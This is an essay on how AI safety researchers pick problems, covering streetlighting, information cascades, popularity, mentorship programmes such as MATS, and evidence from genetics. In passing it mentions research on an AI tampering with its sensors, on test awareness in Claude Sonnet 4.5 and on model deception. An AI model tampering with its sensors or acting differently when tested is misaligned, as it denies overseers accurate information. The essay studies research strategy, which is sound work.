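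This is a good argument for some easier problems. A commenter on *Focus on the Hardest Part First* adds that solving an easier version of a problem builds the tools and intuition for the parts nobody can tackle yet. Yann LeCun made a similar case in a 2017 post, which someone quoted under Wentworth's, noting that the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before the theory of flight. However, his examples are all inventions that worked, and engineers could learn from the ones that didn't. People who expect the first serious alignment failure to be the last have less reason to be reassured.

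The replies also challenged the example of Alice and Bob. One commenter found it overconfident to treat both problems as practically closed, because nobody has proved that either approach must fail. Another thought Alice and Bob had both done something useful, because if the danger is moderate, the field needs people in governance as well as people making gradual progress on debate. A reviewer concluded that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting amounts to correctly prioritising tractable problems.

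Sparse autoencoders are probably the best-documented case supporting Wentworth's view, since researchers kept improving a measure that was a poor guide to whether the tool was useful. But they had good reasons to start, so it is fairer to say that they drifted towards easier work than that they chose the problem because it was easy.

### Recruiting people with more technical training

Wentworth blames the drift mainly on recruitment. He believes that most newcomers come through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, and that these clubs attract fairly typical science undergraduates. He thinks people need about the skill of a physics postdoc to see a way into the core problems, because physicists know many mathematical tools and can often borrow a method from an analogous problem they understand. They don't need a doctorate, and he has only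 an undergraduate degree himself. He would also like people with this skill to form a community largely separate from the current field.

His account of recruitment doesn't match the figures from MATS, a large training programme for new safety researchers. According to a commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, only about 20% of participants in the previous four or so rounds were undergraduates, and about half of those accepted tend to be working professionals. In the latest round, student groups came sixth among the main sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations and posts on X.

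It is unclear whether physicists would do better. Wentworth says they see ways to make headway where others see none, and that many people at ILIAD, a conference for alignment theorists, were making progress. But Bob also felt he was making progress. One commenter asked whether physicists really get further or just spend longer stuck, and whether anything had come out of the conference half a year later. Another thought the work depends more on a willingness to stay confused for years than on unusual intelligence. More training may well help people keep working on a hard problem for longer, but they would still need a way to find out whether they were right.

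### Evidence from genetics

Geneticists can sometimes find out decades later whether the easy targets were the right ones. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) begins with a model in which a field gets stuck even though everyone is rational and well informed. In its numerical example, five people each choose one of five projects, and then choose again. Each project is worth 0, 6 or 15, with probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%. After the first round, everyone learns the value of every project that anyone tried. People who pick the same project each receive its full value.

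If the five people know nothing at the start, they spread out and try all five projects. Each person earns 3.6 on average in the first round and 11.0 in the second, when everyone moves to the best project found, for a total of 14.6. Now suppose that everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. Choosing it twice earns 12. Someone who explored alone would expect 3.6 and then 7.8, or 11.4 in total, so nobody explores and nobody finds a project worth 15. Only the explorer would expect to earn less in the first round, although all five would benefit if the search found a better project.

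The answer changes if very good projects are rarer. With a 5% chance of a 15 and an 85% chance of a 0, people who start with no information get only 6.7 each, so they would be better off with the known project. Wentworth and his critics disagree about a probability like this one, the chance that someone who leaves the lit area will find something much better.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model on 180 people in an online game, in which groups of five looked for gems hidden in mountains. Over 720 rounds, showing a group a medium-value gem at the start lowered its earnings by about 5% and its chance of finding the best gem by 56%, compared with showing it nothing. Showing a low-value gem made no significant difference. The effect of the medium-value gem disappeared when only one player could profit from each mountain.

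They then looked at research on the genetic causes of diseases. For some diseases, the best gene that researchers had found by 2000 was moderately promising, while for others all the early candidates were weak. According to the paper's introduction, the diseases with a moderately promising gene were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough later, and breakthroughs took 2.8 years longer. The figures in the results section are 11 points and 1.7 years. Because the figures are inconsistent and the working paper has not been peer reviewed, the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

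Two diseases illustrate the pattern. In 1982, researchers found a moderate link between one gene and Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol. Many studies followed up on that gene, but researchers didn't find the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early leads on Gardner syndrome, an inherited disorder of the colon, were weak. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

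To address the possibility that some diseases are harder to explain, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that a human gene is cheaper to study if mice have a matching one, so researchers tend to reach it earlier. Diseases for which more of the genes with mouse matches were moderately promising showed the same pattern. One weakness is that the score for how promising a gene is depends partly on how many sources support it, and therefore partly on how much people have studied it.

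The players knew their middling option was worth something, and to some extent so did the geneticists. But a safety researcher often can't tell whether a popular project is worth 6 or 0. The study therefore supports the idea that individually sensible choices can leave a field stuck, but it doesn't test whether people mistake visible progress for value.

Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, come closer to testing that. They used 430 physical, chemical and biological features of 12,948 human genes to predict how many papers researchers had published on each. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the actual numbers. Using just 15 features, including gene length and how much of the gene's product the body makes, worked nearly as well. Scientists had already suspected that all 15 affect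 how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods. Adding the number of papers on matching genes in other organisms raised the correlation to 0.87.

Attention followed importance to some extent. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait, but they received 13 times as much attention as the least-studied ones. Funding followed a similar pattern. Convenience and earlier work on other organisms predicted spending by the US National Institutes of Health with a correlation of 0.70. Known links between genes and diseases had a correlation of only 0.43 by themselves, and adding them to the other predictors raised the correlation only to 0.73. Grants meant for exploratory research were about as concentrated as the rest, with 5% of genes accounting for half of the publications. Until shortly before 2018, nobody had followed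 up the gene with the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis.

These are correlations, and some of the concentration may be justified. A gene whose product is abundant is easier to detect, but it may also do more in the body. Still, geneticists neglected many promising genes even though they have signs of importance that don't depend on how much a gene has been studied. AI safety researchers have no equivalent signs, so they may be even more likely to choose problems because they are easy. Without such signs, they also can't use the genetic data to identify wrongly neglected safety problems.

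A later paper, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, reports that little-studied genes often show up as hits in large experiments, but that researchers drop them when they summarise and write up the results. This looks more like Carol's behaviour than Alice's, since the researchers already had the evidence. Urgency doesn't seem to have changed this. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that early work on the disease also ignored genes that large experiments had flagged, unless people had already studied them for other reasons. It was too soon to say how much those genes mattered.

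### Checking a project for streetlighting

A researcher can ask what would follow if someone fully solved an easier version of a problem. Suppose Carol is worried that an AI system might tamper with its sensors, but she simplifies the problem by assuming it can't. Even if she found a perfect method, she would learn nothing about the case that worried her. She could instead train a small model that does tamper with its sensors and try to recover the truth from it. This is also much easier than the original problem, but it keeps the part that makes it hard, and a method that worked would be worth trying on larger models.

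A researcher should ask what a complete solution would let people do, and then ask the same about the progress she realistically expects. Work on sparse autoencoders would have passed the first test but done poorly on the second, because nobody could say what a slightly better reconstruction would let people do.

*Focus on the Hardest Part First* distinguishes solving an easy part to reach the hard one from solving it to avoid the hard one. The two can feel the same to the researcher, so it helps to write down at the start which result would make the hard part easier and when to return to it. If that date passes and the researcher has moved on to another easy part, they are probably avoiding the hard one.

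Researchers can also ask whether an easy project would still appeal to them if nobody else could see its results until the end. Quick feedback is a good reason to prefer a project if the feedback can show the researcher that they are wrong. A researcher may also need to do a project mainly to have something for the next grant application, but that need isn't evidence that the project matters.

The flinch from hard problems that Wentworth describes takes a few seconds, so a researcher can guard against it by spending a whole day on the hard version of a problem before choosing what to work on. If they still can't find a first step, they have a much better reason to work on something else. Their page of failed attempts might also save the next person a day of work.

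## Choosing problems because they are popular

Before choosing a problem, most researchers see what their colleagues work on, what funders pay for and which papers people talk about. Fashion means choosing a problem because other people have chosen it. From the outside, this looks the same as many people independently reaching the same sound conclusion. For example, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 17 outputs on emergent misalignment from the year to November 2025, although the first paper appeared only in February 2025. People may have joined because others were joining, but anyone could also read the result, reproduce it and decide independently that it mattered.

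To tell whether people are following evidence or fashion, it helps to look at when they start and stop working on a problem. If they are following evidence, interest should rise after new results and fall after bad ones. If they are following fashion, interest should rise after a famous researcher's endorsement or a new grant programme, and bad results should make little difference until someone prominent leaves. Researchers can also test their own choice by trying to defend it without mentioning who else has made it.

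AI safety researchers talk to each other constantly, so it is hard to tell whether they chose a popular problem independently. The best evidence would be the choices of people who had never been in contact. *Big Picture AI Safety* offers weaker evidence. Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer asked 17 experts which research would reduce the risk most, and told them to avoid deferring to others as far as possible. The directions they were most excited about included interpretability, governance research, and black-box evaluations, which test a model without looking inside it. This is some evidence that interpretability was not popular merely because people copied each other. But the experts could hardly set aside years of conversations with colleagues, and interviewees said that too little independent thought was one of the field's mistakes.

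### Information cascades

Copying others can be sensible for each person and still lead the group to a wrong choice. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992).

Suppose researchers take turns choosing between two directions, one of which is better. Each researcher has private evidence, perhaps from a small experiment, that points to the better direction 70% of the time. They can see what earlier researchers chose but not why, and they follow their own evidence when they would otherwise be indifferent.

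The first researcher follows her own evidence. The second does too, because if his evidence conflicts with her choice, the two cancel out and he is indifferent. If the first two choose the same direction, the third sees two pieces of evidence for it and has at most one against, so she joins them regardless of her own evidence. Her choice therefore adds no new evidence, which leaves the fourth researcher in the same position as she was. Everyone from then on copies the others, a pattern called an information cascade.

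A cascade starts once one direction is two choices ahead. In each pair of researchers, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they split, and the next pair starts again from a tie. The chance that the group settles on the worse direction is therefore

$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = \frac{0.09}{0.58} \approx 16\%$$

If 21 people instead voted on their own evidence without seeing anyone else's choice, the majority would be wrong only about 3% of the time. The copying group is about as reliable as five independent voters, however large it grows, because on average only the first three or four people's evidence affects the result. A newcomer who sees two hundred people working on a problem may take this as overwhelming evidence, even though it could be very weak.

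Cascades are also fragile. A cascade that started from a lead of two would reverse if three people published evidence against it, with each piece as reliable as the private evidence. Diners who follow a crowd into a bad restaurant find out the same evening, but in AI safety the evidence that could end a cascade may take years or never come. Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders faded after several teams published practical tests, but those results came well over a year after the paper that started much of the enthusiasm.

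Real researchers do explain their choices, which passes on some of the missing evidence. This helps less if the explanations are also copied. Ten people who learned an argument from the same forum post provide only one argument. An easy precaution is to write down an opinion of a research direction before asking what anyone else thinks.

### How a field should divide its effort

In the cascade model, a direction is equally valuable no matter how many people choose it. But in research, the hundredth person on a problem usually adds less than the tenth, so a field can have too many people working on its best direction.

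The philosopher Philip Kitcher studied this in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). An example with invented numbers shows the main idea. Ten researchers want to solve a problem, and exactly one of two approaches can work. Approach A has a two-thirds chance of being the right one, and approach B has a one-third chance. Each person working on the right approach has a 20% chance of solving the problem, so at least one of $n$ people on it succeeds with probability $1 - 0.8^n$.

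| Division of the ten researchers | Who would choose it | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on A | People who each back the likelier approach | 60% |
| 9 on A, 1 on B | People who each want the credit for solving it | 64% |
| 7 on A, 3 on B | People who each go where they add most | 69% |

The desire for credit helps because people on a crowded approach share the chance of getting it. When all ten work on A, each has about a 6.0% chance of solving the problem, and someone who moved to B alone would have a 6.7% chance. One person therefore gains by moving, but a second would do worse by following than by staying. Kitcher argued that a scientific community whose members are somewhat selfish can divide its work better than one whose members care only about the truth.

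In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens extended the argument to the custom of giving nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argued that this custom is reasonable because a second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, and that the custom encourages scientists to divide their work roughly as society would want.

The desire for credit is probably less effective at spreading researchers out in AI safety. Nobody can confirm who prevented a catastrophe, so researchers get credit for papers that colleagues notice. More colleagues work on popular topics and can notice papers there, so the desire for credit may draw researchers together. Researchers who care about the outcome have another reason to spread out, the neglectedness factor from charity evaluation. Someone who asks where they would add most, instead of which approach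 is most likely to work, will move to B until three people are there.

Kitcher's and Strevens's results assume that scientists have good estimates of each approach's chances and of how many people are already working on it. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg objected to this assumption in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011). When they simulated scientists with more limited knowledge, the results no longer held, and in some conditions they reversed. AI safety researchers know even less about an approach's chances than scientists in most fields do.

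### When sharing results makes a group worse

Cascades form when people see choices without the evidence behind them, but sharing all results may also lead researchers to the worse choice. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman simulated researchers choosing between an established method and a new one of uncertain value. They used whichever method looked better and learned from the results of the people they were connected to. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results decided faster, but settled on the worse method more often than groups in which each person saw only two neighbours' results.

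A simplified version shows why. Suppose the old method works 50% of the time, the new one works 55% of the time, and ten researchers each try the new one ten times. If they pool their results, there is about a 13% chance that fewer than half of the 100 trials succeed and they all give up on the new method. Nobody then produces the results that would show their mistake. If they don't pool them, each researcher has a 26% chance of giving up, but the chance that all ten do is less than one in 600,000, so somebody almost certainly keeps going and the group can still discover that the new method is better.

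Limited communication helps only when results are noisy. With 100 trials each instead of ten, the chance that a fully connected group gives up is less than 0.1%. More generally, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, 2017) shows that Zollman's effect appears only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data and a small difference between the options. AI safety often looks like that. But less connected groups take longer to reach an answer, which is a serious disadvantage for anyone who expects dangerous systems within a few years.

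A field can get much of the protection without secrecy if a few people keep working on an option after most have abandoned it. Zollman later found that researchers with strong initial beliefs can have this effect because they take longer to give up. A field may therefore benefit from some stubborn researchers, as long as they don't all favor the same option.

### How popular is interpretability?

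Interpretability grew from a handful of researchers around 2020 to hundreds by 2025. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates how many full-time-equivalent researchers worked on each agenda. Some of its estimates follow.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|
| Training models to give better outputs ("iterative alignment") | more than 500 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 |
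| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders | 50–100 |
| Monitoring concepts inside a model | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| AI control | 5–50 |
| AE Studio's "neglected approaches" | 15 |
| Safety of brain-like AI | 1–5 |

Interpretability is clearly a much larger field than control, but even more people work on training models to behave better, mostly inside AI companies. The figures are very rough because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The same person can also appear under several agendas, so adding up the interpretability rows would count some people more than once.

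Readers also can't safely convert these figures into shares of the field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that there were about 600 technical AI safety researchers. If more than 500 of them worked on iterative alignment, hardly anyone would be left for the other agendas. The two sources must have counted different things, and a commenter on the growth analysis thought it had missed dozens of organisations.

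A count of papers on sparse autoencoders can't show whether researchers were following a trend or testing the method, even after the evidence turned against it. The review lists 44 outputs on sparse coding in the year to November 2025, although Google DeepMind's team made the topic a lower priority in March. Some of those papers had been under way for months, and several criticise the method, including the study that found no advantage for it on 113 datasets.

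### The charge of deference

Dan Hendrycks thinks interpretability became popular because researchers deferred to a few admired people. Commenting as Dan H under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he asked the community to reflect on its "genius worship culture". His example was the treatment of Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic. Hendrycks had earlier written that the community had not accepted one claim as true because the key individuals it is organised around had ignored it. He called this a problem with small intellectual groups.

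He had made the case against the research itself a few months before the DeepMind post, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025). Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that an explanation short enough for a person to follow can't capture a model whose learned values fill terabytes, and that the rare cases it leaves out are often the dangerous ones. They also list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. For instance, saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a model's decision, but a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. Hendrycks and Hiscott want interpretability to receive attention based on its track record instead of the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

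The same essay also offers another explanation: interpretability appeals to mathematically inclined people who want a neat and complete account of how things work. If that is the main reason, they would have chosen it without anyone to copy. Publishing more criticism might break a cascade but would do little to change a shared taste, which a field could address by recruiting people with different tastes.

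There is evidence that researchers defer to one another, but it can be interpreted in more than one way. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* is a forum post meant to help readers think from Olah's perspective. Its writer finds it useful to ask how particular researchers would see an idea, and treats Olah's perspective as one to try alongside those of Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant. Learning how someone reasons is better than copying what they work on, because a reader can reject the reasoning. But if everyone in a field considers ideas from the same three perspectives, the field has fewer independent opinions than members.

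One reply to Hendrycks was that a few people have far more impact than the rest, so a field should value them highly. Deferring to such a person can be the best policy for an individual, since someone who is right 70% of the time will do better by following an expert who is right 85% of the time. But if two hundred people follow that expert, there is a 15% chance that they are all wrong, which is about as bad as a cascade. The group would do better to hear the expert's reasons and still have some members act on their own evidence.

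### Whether the outcome was foreseeable

Hendrycks seems to have foreseen the disappointment. He left interpretability out of a 2021 list of problems in machine learning safety, and in 2022 he and Woodside gave it low scores that set it apart from eight other areas, so he was not simply predicting that everything would fail. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* raised similar doubts in 2023, before most of the work on sparse autoencoders, by asking what the field's best-known results are for. Its writer had never seen anyone in industry use one popular method for highlighting the parts of an image. The post also admits that these first complaints are based on feeling and that most interpretability research wasn't yet trying to be useful.

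These criticisms show that doubt was possible, but someone could have heard them and still reasonably worked on interpretability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the conventional wisdom for decades was that nobody could understand what happens inside these models, and that Olah was one of the first to attempt it systematically. By this account, which Amodei says his own experience has coloured, the early researchers went against prevailing opinion. A problem that is a good choice for the first 20 people may be a poor one for the next 200, so the early researchers and Hendrycks could both have been right.

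Potts also lists several useful improvements that came from the research. They include an image classifier that set a new standard in 2013 after its developers used a method for tracing a network's decisions, and better language model designs that followed the discovery of a mechanism called induction heads. Most of his examples made models more capable, not safer. They are good evidence against the claim that interpretability has achieved nothing, but they also weaken the 2022 assurance that it had not affected capabilities.

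The best safety example is still the work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The most effective direction in that work came from comparing the model's activity on two short texts. This is close to the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, which is to study patterns across many neurons without first working out what each part does. Hendrycks helped to develop that approach, so he has an interest in the comparison. The example supports moving people between kinds of interpretability more than abandoning the area. The DeepMind team concluded that sparse autoencoders had some use, but not enough to justify the number of people working on them.

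Fashion could also drive people away from an area. An essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott cites DeepMind's decision to deprioritize sparse autoencoders, and the results behind that decision, as evidence against the method. A newcomer who reads the DeepMind report, the essay and a few posts that repeat them might count several independent negative verdicts, even though much of the evidence comes from one team.

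### Looking for what others ignore

A researcher who distrusts fashion could choose problems that few people work on. According to *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, AE Studio, a company with about 15 people working on alignment, looks for promising ideas that others have overlooked, builds prototypes, and works with theorists who need engineers. It particularly wants methods with a "negative alignment tax", which make a model both safer and more capable. Companies would have a commercial reason to adopt such a method, but it could also speed up the development of dangerous systems.

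The review lists only three outputs for AE Studio, too few to judge the policy. One concerns training a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, in the hope that it will deceive people less. (The first version of the entry gave the outputs titles that did not exist, as a commenter pointed out, which is another reason to treat the review's details with care.)

People may have good reasons for neglecting an idea. Suppose 10% of unusual ideas are good, and an expert who examines one pursues it half the time if it is good and 10% of the time if it is bad. An idea nobody has examined still has a 10% chance of being good. If five experts have independently examined it and none pursued it, the chance is only 0.6%. But if one expert rejected it and the other four copied that decision, the chance is nearly 6%. A researcher should therefore try to find out who has examined the idea and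 why they stopped, which may take only a few emails.

An area can also look emptier than it is. The reviewers say they mostly capture work on problems that are already clear enough to write a paper about, so the figures may omit people who are still working out what the problem is.

### The cost of moving

People who already work on a popular problem have to consider what they would lose by leaving. Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues measured this loss across millions of papers in *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025). They judged how far a scientist had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the same person's earlier work. About 7% of the papers closest to the author's earlier work reached the top 5% of their field by citations, compared with about 2% of those furthest from it.

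Scientists might change research areas because their work is already going badly, which would make moving look more harmful than it is. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied unexpected events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, that pushed people out of an area or drew them into one, and again found a substantial penalty. The penalty appeared across fields and career stages and has grown over the past five decades.

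A drop from 7% to 2% could cancel most of the benefit of choosing a neglected problem. In the example that introduced neglectedness, one more researcher did four times as much good on the small problem as on the crowded one. If moving to the small problem cut that researcher's output by the same proportion as the drop in highly cited papers, they would do only about 14% more good than by staying on the crowded one.

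Citations are a poor measure of how much a paper reduces risk, however, and a paper may get few citations because few people study its subject. The comparison also covers only one paper at a time. By a researcher's second or third paper on a new problem, their earlier work includes that problem, so the new paper is much closer to what they have done before. Someone who plans to work on the problem for five years can accept a bad first year more easily than someone with a one-year grant.

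Many useful changes of research direction are also small. When DeepMind's interpretability researchers gave up on almost completely reverse-engineering networks, they applied their existing probes, steering methods and knowledge of how models work to problems such as test awareness, so they did not have to become beginners again.

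## Choosing problems because a mentor is available

Many newcomers to AI safety get their first problem from a mentor, an established researcher who supervises them for a few months and often supplies the project. They could in principle start on any problem, since they have no earlier work to lose, but they are not yet ready to choose well. Relying on a mentor spares them that decision. It also means that what the field works on depends partly on who has time to supervise.

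### How fellows get their projects

In the Anthropic Fellows Program, full-time researchers at Anthropic, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) write proposals of about 700 words and pitch them to fellows. According to Baig and colleagues, a project should take one or two people four months and can use up to $15,000 of computing a month. The proposals they collected were on AI control, scalable oversight (supervising models more capable than their supervisors) and model organisms (models given a flaw so that researchers can study it).

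Fellows choose from a list that others have already shortened. In the first selection round for the January 2026 cohort, 74 proposals competed for the chance to be pitched. An organisation's needs can also narrow the list. When Baig and colleagues had a model write proposals of this kind, they told it that ideas must be useful to Anthropic and must not involve interpretability beyond probes. Those rules applied only to the model, but a researcher deciding what to pitch may well apply similar ones without writing them down.

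The MATS training programme is larger and more varied. It planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors over 10 to 12 weeks, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. About 2,200 people applied, according to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, so roughly one in 18 got a place. *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors for the year before, when 115 people applied to be mentors. For winter 2027, MATS offers fellows $6,400 a month to live on and up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical work.

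MATS has also moved to three fellowships a year. If all three were as large as the summer one, 360 newcomers would join each year. The 2025 growth analysis put the whole technical field at about 600 people, though the two numbers aren't directly comparable because some fellows work on policy or biosecurity. Still, about a hundred mentors could shape a large part of the research done over the next few years.

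MATS groups its projects into streams, each with its own mentors and research agenda. Fellows have much more say over their research problem in some streams than in others.

| Stream in summer 2026 | How fellows get a problem |
|---|---|
| Joint stream with mentors from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere | Dozens of researchers pitch projects, fellows try some out for about a week and state their preferences, and each then gets a project |
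| Control and monitoring | The mentor proposes several projects, but fellows can also pitch their own |
| Agent foundations | Mentor and fellow talk about their interests and aim to settle on a topic by week 2 |
| Alignment Research Center (theory of neural networks) | Mentor and fellow decide together, within the centre's research goals |
| Benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity | The mentors assign the direction, and fellows have freedom in how they pursue it |

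Much of the choice of research problem happens during admission to MATS. Applicants for winter 2027 first pick from seven broad tracks and then apply to streams. Mentors rank the applicants, applicants rank the streams, and MATS matches them. People can apply to as many streams as they like within the tracks where they advance, so if someone applies to eight and gets one offer, the admissions process determines their research direction.

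Applicants to the empirical track also take standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill. Experienced safety researchers agreed about typical proposals no more often than chance, so it's hard to see which answers on a test of taste could be marked correct. Unless its questions cover clearer cases, the test may partly select people who share the taste of whoever wrote it.

### Mentors as a source of labelled data

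Neel Nanda bases his argument for following a mentor on a comparison between research taste and a neural network. Learning only from one's own projects is like training a network by letting it act and occasionally telling it whether things went well. A network learns much faster from many examples labeled with the right answer. A mentor can supply such examples, because a newcomer can ask which of two experiments to run and get an answer, with reasons, in a minute.

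Nanda recommends that before a meeting, newcomers write down their questions, what they think the mentor will say, and why. When an answer surprises them, they try to find out what the mentor knew or noticed that they didn't. They then repeat the reasoning in their own words until the mentor agrees that they have understood it. The same method works for project ideas. Newcomers privately rate each idea out of ten, ask the mentor to do the same, and discuss the largest differences. A fellow who made five predictions for each of 12 weekly meetings would get feedback on 60 predictions in the time it takes to finish one project.

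A mentor also lets newcomers put off the skill that is slowest to learn, coming up with good research ideas. Nanda tells beginners not to worry about this, and to take an idea from a mentor or extend a published paper while they practise running and interpreting experiments. When he began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. Some of the benefit is easy to overlook, such as the mentor knowing the earlier work or pressing a fellow to drop a project that isn't making progress.

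The analogy is weak because the labels can be wrong. A mentor might be right about 70% of choices between two options, and a newcomer might learn to predict that mentor's answer 90% of the time. If the newcomer's misses are unrelated to whether the mentor is right, the newcomer is right 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time. That is much better than guessing, but the newcomer has only seen the 90% and could easily mistake it for the accuracy of their own judgement.

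Nanda warns that many mentors are not great researchers, and some have taste that doesn't suit the field they supervise in. Good mentors also change their minds. Nanda now says some of his papers belonged to a fad for small improvements to sparse autoencoders. A fellow who learned to predict his answers in early 2024 would presumably have learned to value that work more than Nanda does today.

### When twenty people share one mentor

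A fellow who copies a mentor's mistake loses a few months, but if many fellows copy the same mistake, the field may have nobody working on the better problem. Suppose 20 newcomers each choose between two problems, one of which is worth working on. Each newcomer's own judgement is right 55% of the time, and an experienced mentor's is right 70%.

| Who decides | Expected number of good choices | Chance that all 20 choose badly |
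|---|---|---|
| Each newcomer alone | 11 | less than 0.001% |
| One mentor for everyone | 14 | 30% |
| One mentor for 15 of them, while five decide alone | 13.25 | 0.6% |
| Four mentors, with five newcomers each | 14 | 0.8% |

Deferring to the mentor is the right policy for each newcomer. It is also right for the field if every good choice adds the same amount, since 14 good choices are better than 11. But returns usually diminish as a problem gets crowded, and the 30% risk matters a great deal in a field that might have little time to correct its mistakes. Letting a quarter of the newcomers choose for themselves would remove nearly all of that risk and lose less than one good choice on average. Unlike an information cascade, this risk doesn't depend on newcomers watching their peers. The result would be the same if each of them asked the mentor in private.

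Using four mentors looks even better because the table leaves out the extra effort involved. The table also assumes that their mistakes are independent, but four people who spent years on the same team might all be wrong almost as often as any one of them is.

The mix of available mentors also reflects what organisations hired for and funded several years ago, because a researcher usually needs a job or a grant to supervise anyone. If 70% of mentors work on one research direction and fellows spread evenly among mentors, 70% of fellows will train in that direction. When those fellows become mentors, the proportion will still be 70%, even if the direction has become much less important. John Wentworth blames the field's drift towards easy problems on the people it recruits, but a fixed mix of mentors could hold back even ideal recruits.

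The proportion can change, because people change direction after a fellowship and programmes choose their mentors. MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026, so it could have a lot of influence over the mix. It has also expanded from five tracks in summer 2025 to seven.

Teaching materials can steer people in the same way as mentors. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda said that interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. Part of the reason was the romantic appeal of understanding an alien mind. But interpretability also had better tutorials, including his own guides, than newer areas of safety, and beginners needed less computing to get started. Nanda has also contributed to the field's popularity by mentoring about 60 MATS fellows.

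### What happened to protégés in other sciences

AI safety is too young for anyone to have followed mentors and their students through whole careers, but researchers have done this in other fields. In *Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields* (2020), Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi studied the records of nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who had published 1.17 million papers between 1960 and 2017. To separate what mentors teach from the reputation that brings them good students, they compared the protégés of mentors who later won a prize with the protégés of mentors who had similar records at the time of the training but never won one.

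The protégés of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars in their fields. They were also more likely to pioneer research topics of their own. The protégés who did best studied original topics rather than following their mentors' topics, and wrote at most a small fraction of their papers with their mentors.

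Ma and colleagues' results fit the idea that a good mentor passes on a way of working that is useful on any problem. But protégés who leave their mentor's topic may differ from those who stay, which could make leaving look helpful even if it has no effect. Suppose half of all protégés are strong, with a 20% chance of a distinguished career, and half are average, with a 5% chance, whatever topic they choose. If 60% of the strong protégés and 30% of the average ones leave their mentor's topic, 15% of the leavers will have distinguished careers, compared with about 10% of the stayers.

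Two other things could exaggerate the benefit. Prize committees reward people who open up a topic, so when a protégé does equally good work on a mentor's topic, the mentor may get the credit. People whose original ideas failed early may also have left science without publishing much, and the study would largely miss them. The finding is about whole careers, so it gives no reason to turn down a mentor's project in the first few months.

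Early deaths of leading scientists provide a cleaner test of how leaders affect a field, because nobody chooses when these deaths happen. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared the small fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active with similar fields whose leaders were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published about 20% fewer papers in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work, and an unusually large share of them became highly cited.

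Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still in the field. They also entered less readily where the star's collaborators still had influence over journals or grants. This doesn't show that the stars had been wrong about which problems mattered, and the collaborators may have published less simply because they had lost a partner and a laboratory. The effect on outsiders is also fairly small. But it suggests a drawback that a fellowship would find hard to measure, because someone who thinks the leading mentors are working on the wrong problems may never apply and so won't appear in any count of applicants or alumni.

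### Is the training system too closed?

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that this drawback is serious because the field has built its own system of training, funding and publishing outside universities. A young researcher can learn the subject, win a grant and publish on a forum without anyone outside the community judging the work. A small circle of donors, many with ties to effective altruism, funds much of this system, including MATS. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has spent more than $205 million on groups working on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. Many people in the field live in the same few places and are close friends or couples. The article concludes that research is concentrated in a few clusters when the field should be pursuing a wider range of approaches.

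Interpretability is one of the article's examples. Academics in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability ignore their conferences and rediscover old methods, but some of those academics have moved towards interpretability themselves. The article quotes a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, which puts this shift down partly to demand: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." If they are right, a subject that attracts students gains supervisors as a result, which makes it easier for more students to choose it.

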